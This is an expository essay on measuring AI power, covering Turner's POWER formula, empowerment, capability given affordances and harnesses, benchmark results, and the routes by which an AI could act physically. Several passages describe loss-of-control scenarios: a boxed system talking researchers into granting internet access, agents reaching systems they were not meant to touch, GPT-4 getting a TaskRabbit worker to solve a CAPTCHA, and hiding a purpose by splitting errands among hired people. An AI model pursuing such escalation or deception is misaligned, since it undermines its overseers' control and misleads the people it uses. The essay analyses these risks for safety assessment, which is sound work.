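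This example is less reassuring than it looks, because a system that depends on an economy has a reason to influence the people who run it, especially if they might switch the system off. Levinstein and Rushing allow for this, and expect a system to behave more aggressively if it sees humans as a threat to its survival or needs large amounts of a raw material that they need too. Their conclusion is agnostic. Their personal estimate, which is a judgement rather than a derived figure, is a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity. They do establish that "it will want robust plans" and "it will want to control what we need" are separate claims, and that anyone who infers the second from the first has to explain what the system's goal is and why control is the best way to achieve it.

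### POWER

The best-known formula for power is a version of the goal agnostic idea. The computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues proposed it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states together with actions that move an agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A goal is a *reward function*, which gives every state a number. They write the measure in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word:

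POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the state the agent is in, which represents its position.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s.
- D is a probability distribution over reward functions. It sets out which goals the agent might have and how likely each one is.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents patience. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step from now is worth 90% of the same reward today.
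- V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that a perfect planner with goal R can expect to collect from state s onwards.
- E means the average over all the goals in D, weighted by their probability.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, so the reward reflects no control over the future. The fraction at the front turns the total reward into an average per step. Without it, a patient agent would score higher simply because its total includes more steps.

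Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, because it can pick the better one. Turner and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the agent can stay where it is or step to a second state from which it must immediately return. A very patient agent then has a POWER of 7/12, or about 0.58, because even when the second state is better, the agent can collect its reward only half the time. POWER therefore reflects how well an agent can hold on to an outcome as well as how many outcomes it can reach.

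Legg and Hutter's formula fixes the agent and averages over environments, which removes the effect of any one position. Turner and colleagues instead fix the position, average over goals, and assume that the agent plans perfectly. POWER therefore measures only the agent's position, so two agents in the same state, with the same D and the same γ, have the same POWER even if one is much more intelligent than the other.

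That assumption has odd results, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Any reader could buy the winning lottery ticket by taking the right actions, and a perfect planner who knew how the world worked would take them. This possibility raises the reader's measured POWER, although nobody would normally say she has the power to win the lottery.

The choice of D matters just as much. If the only goal in D is to be dead, then a dead agent has the maximum possible POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how often one position has more POWER than another. If the first position offers a copy of every useful option that the second has, plus some extra, it has more POWER at least as often as the second does. But "more power" means "better for most goals" only if all the swapped goals deserve equal weight. People don't choose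 goals for themselves or for AI systems by shuffling rewards among states, so we may learn little from the result about the goals that agents actually have.

Seeking POWER is not always sensible. In one of Turner and colleagues' small environments, an agent chooses between a route to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a route to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The route to the state with less POWER is better for two-thirds of goals, because the other route is a detour. Similarly, a mathematician who wants to prove theorems takes a detour if she spends twenty years getting rich first.

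In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the theory, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that the theory unrealistically treats reward as what the agent wants, when developers actually use reward as a signal to adjust a model during training, and the trained model need not want reward at all. The original paper already contained a milder warning that its theorems do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to agents that plan imperfectly and cannot observe everything, which answers some of the criticism. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) still finds five problems with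 the leading theorems of this type.

Most of this criticism concerns whether AI systems will *seek* power, and it is a much weaker objection to using POWER to compare positions. Someone can accept that a state with nine exits is a better position than a state with two, yet reject every prediction about which one a trained model will move towards.

### Empowerment

A second measure does without goals altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would answer yes at once, even with no bottle to open and without imagining two versions of their future life. They also prefer to be rich, healthy and free. Salge and colleagues suggest that what these preferences have in common is preparedness, and they measure it as the amount of influence an agent could have on what it will later perceive:

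𝔈 = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The symbols mean the following:

- 𝔈 is the agent's empowerment, measured in bits.
- A is the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions.
- S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards.
- H(S) is the entropy of S, which measures how uncertain an observer is about S before learning anything.
- H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows which action the agent took.
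- I(A; S) is the difference, called mutual information. It measures how much the action reveals about the result.
- "max" means that the formula uses whichever mixture of actions makes this difference largest, because empowerment is about what the agent could do and not what it will do.

Engineers call this maximum a *channel capacity* and use it to calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the world replaces the telephone line, and the agent sends messages through it to its future self.

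A person in a lift with two buttons has one bit of empowerment if each button always takes her to its own floor, because she controls the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the lift ignores the buttons, she has none. If the lift goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, her empowerment falls by almost half, to 0.53 bits.

When chance plays no part, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Two reachable states give 1 bit, and nine give 3.17. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. They count the squares it could occupy after five moves, so a dead end scores low and an open junction scores high. The same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, which makes it attractive for comparing very different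 kinds of agent.

The formula counts only influence that the agent perceives. If a clerk leaks a document and never learns that it brought down a minister, the formula doesn't count the minister's fall toward the clerk's power. To account for the agent's beliefs, *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A new president who doesn't know about an old emergency law has more objective than subjective empowerment. The reverse may be true if she thinks the central bank will take her orders.

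Empowerment also has technical drawbacks. Someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and Turner and colleagues describe a simple environment in which the score keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. The larger problem is that empowerment measures possibility and not reward, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states, so options that nobody would want count as much as any others.

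*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a person has more empowerment when she can achieve none of her goals than when she can achieve any one of them. She has four possible goals and three turns, and a robot decides which controls will respond to her. Under the first arrangement, she gets seven working switches that have no effect on her goals. On each turn she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which gives her 8 choices a turn and 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second arrangement, the switches don't work, but she can achieve any one of her four goals with certainty. She can pick one goal on one of the three turns or do nothing, which gives her only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise her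 empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement.

Counting a person's options can greatly overstate their power. A ceremonial president may choose among hundreds of different speeches, banquets and ribbon-cuttings, but none of them would help her change the law as she would like.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to start from a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which they call individual power:

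I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over every goal g in a list of candidates

C(s, g) is the probability that a person in state s would achieve goal g if she pursued it. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much the measure favours reliable success. If ζ is 2, a goal she would achieve half the time contributes only a quarter as much as a certain one. With four certain goals, her individual power is 2 bits. With the useless switches, it is minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero. The measure uses the best available model of how the person actually behaves, whereas POWER assumes perfect planning, so a confused person in a strong position scores lower than a clear-headed one. It also requires a list of goals, and the choice of goals can change the result.

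These measures agree moderately well in environments without useless options or faulty controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 such environments at random, each with 50 states, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on individual power. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement would be worse in the real world, which contains both useless options and faulty controls.

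### How ability and position combine

POWER does not measure an agent's ability, and individual power combines ability and position in a single number. Varying the two separately helps show how they interact. Turner and colleagues do this in an appendix by replacing POWER's perfect planner with an agent that follows the best plan it knows.

In their example, the agent first goes left or right. The left leads to two final states, both easy to find. The right leads to three, but only one is easy to find, and the other two each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. A perfect planner has more POWER on the right, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that hasn't found the hidden actions can reach only one state on the right, so it has more POWER on the left, 2/3 against 1/2.

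A simpler version fits the head of state and the citizen. Suppose an agent can reach n end states and stay in whichever it chooses, and each has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that all n rewards fall below a number x in that range is xⁿ, so the best reward averages n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. POWER approaches n/(n + 1) as γ approaches 1, because a very patient agent gives almost no weight to the rewards along the way.

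Now suppose that the agent can examine only k of the n end states before it has to choose. It picks the best one it has examined and expects k/(k + 1). In this model n stands for position and k for planning ability. Give the citizen 2 reachable end states and the office-holder 9:

| End states the planner is able to examine | Citizen (2 reachable) | Office-holder (9 reachable) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
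| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The citizen cannot get past 0.67, however clever she is, because she has only two end states to examine. Taking office would give her nine, but she would stay at 0.67 if she could still examine only two. She would reach 0.90 only if she took office and could examine all nine.

Intelligence and position are each worth more to an agent that has more of the other, because the smaller of n and k determines the result. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much of a successful president's power comes from her mind and how much from her office. A capable AI system in a minor role may look harmless for the same reason the clever citizen does, but it could achieve far more as soon as somebody gives it more options.

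The pattern is much more reliable than the actual numbers. The gain from 2 options to 9 looks modest, and going from 9 to 99 adds only another 0.09, because the model spreads rewards evenly between 0 and 1, so a few options usually include a good one. Suppose instead that one outcome in a hundred is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The best of 2 is then worth about 0.02 on average, the best of 9 about 0.09 and the best of 99 about 0.63. If the goals that matter most are rare and hard to reach, position matters much more than it does in the table, and so does the ability to search.

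In the model, end states are also unrelated to one another. Real options come in groups of similar ones, and nine versions of the same tax bill are hardly nine options. The citizen's two options need not be among the office-holder's nine either, as with Levinstein and Rushing's baseball player. A good planner can guess which options are worth examining instead of choosing them at random, and a bad planner may examine an option carefully and still misjudge it. The model also leaves out other people, although many of a president's options exist only while a legislature or an army cooperates.

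Most importantly, the model treats n and k as separate, but in practice each can change the other. An office comes with staff who examine options on the holder's behalf, so position can make up for some lack of ability. Conversely, a citizen with only two options might find that one leads to a better job, which leads to more options. If she can keep doing this, her limit of 0.67 is temporary. The model doesn't estimate how long this would take or whether anyone would stop her.

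## What the same mind can do with different tools and access

In the model of the citizen and the office-holder, each planner has a fixed ability to examine options. The number of options a real planner can examine depends on their knowledge, tools and time, which any claim about capability has to specify. Practice and access matter too. An accountant who suspects theft at her firm may need years of practice to notice an invoice that looks wrong, and she can't look at any invoices without the password to the accounts.

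What an AI model can do also depends on its knowledge, practice, time, memory, tools and access. Its knowledge and practice come mostly from training, but a user can add to them by supplying text. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks until its instructions include the manual for a piece of attack software. A model's time is largely the amount of computation it may use before answering. The harness supplies memory and tools, and access determines which accounts and machines those tools can reach.

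Claims about what AI can do often leave all of this out. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* gives the example of the claim that CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, can deceive humans. The claim leaves out which humans, how many messages CICERO may send them, and whether they know they are dealing with a machine.

### Three kinds of capability

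Sharkey and his co-authors work at Apollo Research, and their framework is the source of the term "absolute capabilities". They distinguish three kinds of capability by the affordances that each one assumes:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any possible set of affordances.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current situation.

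A trained model that nobody has loaded onto a computer has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual or reachable capability. A model that has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with GPT-4, which might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could find a calculator online if it had a browser.

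Contextual capability is close to what Morriss calls ableness. Absolute capability is much looser. Read literally, "any possible set of affordances" could include a button that empties a bank, so any system that can press a button would have the absolute capability to empty a bank. The definition is more useful if it covers only affordances that somebody might realistically provide.

Training can increase a model's absolute capabilities while the other two barely change. A model that learns from a fixed collection of text can only predict more of that text during training. It may still be learning to write computer viruses, but nobody will see that ability until someone gives the model a way to use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to test models during training as well as before release.

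Reachable capabilities are the hardest to measure. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. It can do very little at first, but if it is persuasive enough, it might talk the researchers into giving it internet access. Testing the system alone can't show how likely this is, because it depends partly on the researchers.

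### One model in three settings

Suppose the plumbing firm uses an AI model in its office, and a flat needs a valve that the firm doesn't stock. At first, the model can only read and write text. It can identify the valve from the plumber's description and draft an order, but a person has to send it. To do anything more, the model would have to influence whoever reads its answers, perhaps by recommending that the firm give it a browser.

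With a browser, the model can check which suppliers have the valve and read the manufacturer's manual, which may improve its diagnosis. Many websites also let visitors send messages, open accounts and upload files, so some of the model's new capabilities depend on what other people's websites allow.

The firm then connects its payment account. The model's reasoning has not improved at any step, but it can now buy the valve and pay a courier to deliver it. It could also rent computers or hire a stranger to run an errand, so it can do some things in the physical world without a robot or laboratory of its own. The account is far more useful to a model that already has a browser, because without one it would have few places to spend the money.

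Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, separate affordances from *permissions*, which are a system's authorisations to use them. The payment account is an affordance, and permission to spend up to £200 with three approved suppliers allows only a narrow use of it. They recommend that an organisation first ask whether the task needs the affordance at all, then consider every action it would make possible, and then grant only the permissions the task requires.

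If the £200 limit appears only in the model's instructions, it works only as long as the model follows them. The model's behaviour matters much less if the bank enforces the limit. Sharkey and colleagues suggest requiring a person's approval before a system spends money, runs code, goes online or starts new copies of itself. This helps only if the person reads the requests, and an office manager who gets fifty a day may soon start approving them unread.

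### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Access alone doesn't create the risk of losing control that people fear from AI. The firm's payroll software can empty the same bank account, but people don't worry that it will escape human control. Bengio and colleagues argue that this risk requires intelligence, affordances and *goal-directedness* together. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They claim that eliminating any one of the three would remove most of the risk.

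Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which keeps the intelligence but restricts goals and affordances. It would output only estimates of how probable an answer is, and would not try to bring anything about. They restrict both goals and affordances because each comes in degrees and one safeguard might fail.

The three conditions are a useful check on arguments that mention only intelligence, but a system that meets only one of them when it is released could meet all three soon afterwards. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and connect it to software that carries out the answers. The user would then supply the goal and the software would supply the affordances. Their claim also covers only loss of control, and AI could cause harm in other ways. A model with no goals could still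 help a person who wants to make a weapon, and a computer worm can do a lot of damage with hardly any intelligence.

### The same model in two harnesses

The clearest recent evidence that a harness can change what a model achieves comes from ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the aim. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed, so it isn't simply the percentage of games completed.

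In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

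The two headline scores come from different settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

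The difference is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. More memory also cut the cost of the high-effort run from about $41,000 with the Standard harness to $19,000 with the Provider Adapter.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored so badly. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, began deleting the oldest messages too. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

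Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores. But ARC Prize's later results for Astra, on games that are not fully public, support the same conclusion.

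These comparisons show that a model can score low because the harness makes it forget. They don't show that the harness accounts for most of Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory settings, so a good deal of the difference must come from Astra itself, even allowing for the different sets of games. The Provider Adapter scores are also too close to 100% to show much about how far extra reasoning would help on harder problems.

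Researchers might reasonably disagree about which score to call Astra's ability. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, which is better for ranking them. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use, which are better for predicting what a customer's copy will do.

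Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but it is 37 points smaller than the one people were sharing.

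ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline could not run code and had no scratch pad.

None of these harnesses gave Astra access to email, money or people it could persuade. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. A score of 99.9% is therefore strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games, but very weak evidence of how much power it has.

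### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. While the harnesses changed how well Astra could use its own earlier thinking, safeguards mainly change which requests a user can get a model to carry out. For example, a developer might use a second model to block dangerous questions before they reach the main model, or to check its answers before the user sees them.

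The more restricted version may do worse on a hacking test only because the safeguards worked on those questions, so a lower score doesn't show that it knows less about hacking. The score helps estimate what an ordinary customer could do with the model. To estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a customer could do after getting around the safeguards, an assessor should look at the less restricted version.

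The existence of two versions doesn't show how well the safeguards work. Equal scores in mathematics wouldn't show this either, because a filter for dangerous requests shouldn't affect algebra. Sharkey and colleagues cite the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter only partly succeeded in blocking sexually explicit pictures. Assessors therefore have to test a safeguard separately before relying on it, preferably with people trying hard to defeat it.

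### Succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably

Saying that Jian can hit a home run also leaves open how often he does, since it is true even if he usually misses. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, specifies the success rate. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

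In late 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the same suite of mostly software tasks. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% made the horizon about ten times shorter. Extending METR's fitted curve would put the 90% horizon at about 7 minutes. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. METR has since revised the suite, and newer models have much longer horizons.

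Which horizon matters depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt. It has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of completing ten such steps in a row. A 50% success rate is therefore alarming in a system that can keep trying to break into a computer network, but close to useless in one that has to run a long operation without a mistake.

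Repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent, though. A 50% success rate could mean that a model completes each task half the time, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never the others. Retrying helps a great deal in the first case but not in the second. Anyone using a time horizon to assess a particular danger would need to know which case is closer to the truth for that kind of task.

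### From writing code to releasing software

Even a reliable improvement at a task may have only a small effect on the final result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It combined public records of their work with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. They chose the earlier year because many people who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The tools came from three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which complete a whole task and hand it back.

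A *commit* is a bundle of changes that a developer saves with a short description. A *pull request* asks colleagues to review changes before they become part of a project, and a *release* is a packaged version for people to use. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
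| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported |

Adding the columns gives the study's best-known results, increases of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. Only the commit total includes the autonomous agents, because they couldn't publish releases themselves and Demirer and colleagues report no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

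Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. AI makes writing code much faster, but people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready. In their model, the effect of a gain at one stage on the next is

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which output rises at the first stage, and G is the resulting factor at the next. θ (theta) measures how heavily the next stage relies on the first, and σ (sigma) measures how easily output from the first stage can replace human work at the next. They estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The formula holds human work fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which would increase the gain.

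The results may partly reflect timing, since developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to two products without AI. They could not establish a lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Timing might therefore explain part of the AI effect, but not most of it. AI tools may also write longer code to do the same job. If so, the lines of code exaggerate how much work the developers did, and part of the gain that seems to be lost at later stages never existed.

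The figures for releases are also the least certain. They cover only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, and the effect appears gradually, so some software may have reached users after the study period ended. Supervised use of Claude Code came with 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The AI models also changed during the study. The effect of Claude Code on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, and the tools have improved since then.

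The gap continues after release. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

This is good evidence against predicting economic results directly from performance at a task, but it is less reassuring about deliberate harm. Many of the slow stages exist because careful developers want to check their work and need customers to choose it. Someone writing a computer virus can skip most of the checking and doesn't need customers.

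### What a risk assessment has to specify

A capability score is of limited use for assessing risk unless it is reported with the harness, computing budget, tools, permissions, number of attempts and success rate that counts as a pass. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the score applies to the system a company is about to use. If the plumbing firm's model passed its safety test on Monday with only a text box and got access to the payment account on Tuesday, the test didn't cover anything it could do with money.

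Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever somebody proposes to change a system's affordances, which includes giving it new tools, weakening its guardrails or releasing it to more people. A system that talks to a million users has more ways to affect the world than one that talks to ten. They want developers to widen access in stages and check for danger at each one. They acknowledge that their framework puts safety ahead of cost, which could be considerable because companies connect models to new software all the time. A cheaper approach would be to test a model once with more access than anyone plans to give it, and repeat the test only when somebody wants to go further. Even this test could reveal a dangerous ability without being able to prove that a model has none.

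Access can also change without anyone proposing it. A thief may copy the model, a user may build a better harness, or the system may gain access on its own, as AI agents did in 2026 when they reached external systems they were not supposed to touch. A system's absolute capabilities and its affordances are independent in principle, but Sharkey and colleagues expect them to rise together among the most capable systems, because those systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves elsewhere. An assessment that assumes a model will have only the access its developer intended is therefore least reliable for the models that could do the most damage.

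## Acting on the physical world

Accounts and passwords let an AI system move information and money. To open a valve or mix two chemicals, it also needs an actuator, its own or somebody else's. Engineers call the actuator part of a *control loop*. A sensor measures something, a controller determines the response, the actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures again to show whether it worked. For example, a thermostat reads 17°C, switches on the boiler, and keeps taking readings until the room reaches 20°C.

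Suppose the water behind a dam is 16 cm too high and a computer operates the sluice gates. Every hour, the computer measures the excess and orders the gates to release a fraction g of it. The gates are rusty and carry out only a fraction a of the order. If no more water flows in, then

new excess = (1 − g × a) × old excess

With g at 0.5 and perfect gates, the excess falls from 16 cm to 8, then 4, then 2. If rust cuts a to 0.5, the excess falls only to 12 cm in the first hour, but the computer can detect this at the next reading and double its orders to restore the original pace. If the motors are dead, a is 0 and the excess stays at 16 cm whatever the computer orders. Intelligence can make up for a weak actuator, but not for one that doesn't work at all. Even a good actuator has limits, since a fully open gate lets through only so much water.

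An AI system without a body can complete this loop by controlling robots, by using equipment already on a network, or by getting people to act on what it writes.

### Robots and automated laboratories

A robot needs power, maintenance and software that turns decisions into movements. The world has many robots, but most can do very little. The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026 that factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Most are arms fixed in one place, so somebody who took control of a welding arm in a car factory could ruin cars or injure a worker there, but couldn't use the arm anywhere else.

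Humanoid robots are supposed to be more versatile because they fit into places built for people. Estimates of their number vary widely. According to *The Involuted Biped*, Western market researchers counted 13,000 to 18,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, while a Chinese industry body counted about 20,000 in China alone. Shipments rose to nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*.

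Alex Zhou, who founded the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand humanoid robots are doing useful work and says that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which reports his estimate, also reports that Agility Robotics, a humanoid maker that listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, had first-half revenue of $174,362. Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a production line in 2026, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that the company is keeping this year's robots for its own tests and that Elon Musk still considers reliability a central obstacle.

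The best-documented jobs for humanoid robots are simple and repetitive. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites Figure AI's own numbers for a robot that spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, the equivalent of only 125 ten-hour shifts. At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed arm. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts their success rate above 98%. At one part every 40 seconds, a 2% failure rate would mean almost two failures an hour, and a person may have to deal with each one.

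Laboratories suit current AI models better, because the containers have standard shapes and stay in set positions. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and run them on laboratory robots. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of protein-making reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, using the results of each round to design the next, and had cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, and people still prepared and loaded the materials. But the model ran a complete control loop, acting through robots and receiving results from laboratory instruments. An outsider using such a laboratory would need its owner to accept the order, and the work would stop if the supplies ran out or the robots jammed.

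### Equipment already on a network

Pumps, power stations, locks and cars often have computers that accept remote commands. A system that can send those commands can use machines that somebody else has paid for and maintains. It needs either the operator's permission or a way to break in, and it has to understand what the equipment does.

Google gave this kind of permission in 2018, when it let an AI system control the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the local controls checked before applying. The operators could take over at any time.

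In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Opening the circuit breakers took very little time, but the hackers had probably spent at least six months inside the companies' networks learning how to do it. Engineers then drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A more intelligent attacker might have needed much less preparation, but it still could not have stopped the engineers from closing the breakers unless it had damaged the equipment or kept them out of the substations.

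Networked equipment is therefore the fastest of these routes once an attacker has access, but the least flexible. An attacker who hijacks a pump can flood a cellar or leave a town without water, but can't use the pump to build things.

### People who act on a system's words

People are the most versatile actuators available. They can climb stairs, repair a robot and notice when a delivery has gone to the wrong address. A system can reach them with only text, but it has to give them a reason to act. They might act because it pays them, because they trust its advice, or because it issues instructions on behalf of their employer, as software already does when it directs warehouse workers to their next shelf.

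The physicist Stephen Hawking had enormous influence though he could barely move. He developed motor neurone disease at 21 and lost his voice in 1985. In his last years, he wrote about one word a minute by twitching a cheek muscle to choose letters on a screen. *A Brief History of Time*, which he finished after losing his voice, sold more than ten million copies. He remained a professor at Cambridge until 2009.

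Hawking depended on many people to do all this. Nurses looked after him day and night, assistants maintained his equipment and helped prepare his lectures, and students worked through calculations with him. In *Hawking Incorporated* (2012), the anthropologist Hélène Mialet describes his working life as the product of a network of people and machines. The people helped because they admired him, cared about him, wanted to do physics or were paid. Hawking didn't have to deceive them, and they would presumably have refused to help him commit a serious crime.

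Hawking's career is good evidence that a mind can have large effects with very little bandwidth when many people are willing to help. It is weaker evidence that an AI system could get the same help for a purpose its helpers would reject. An AI model can write to thousands of people at once, which Hawking never could, but he had a reputation, colleagues and the support of a university. A system that relies on people also has a reason to keep them alive. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI without a physical presence might want humans around to trade with.

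An AI can pay people to do physical tasks instead of relying entirely on their goodwill. During safety tests in 2023, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, though a researcher operated the website for it. Since February 2026, a site called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people directly for physical errands. A Wired journalist who signed up that month found mostly promotional work for AI companies, so the site is evidence that agents can hire people, but not that they were directing much physical work.

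Hired people are slow compared with a computer. An errand takes hours or days, and the system needs a photograph, a sensor or a second person to confirm that the worker did it properly. Workers can also misunderstand, give up or call the police. A system could hide its purpose by splitting a job into harmless-looking errands for different people, but each worker would then know less about what to do if something went wrong.

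### A trial with novices in a laboratory

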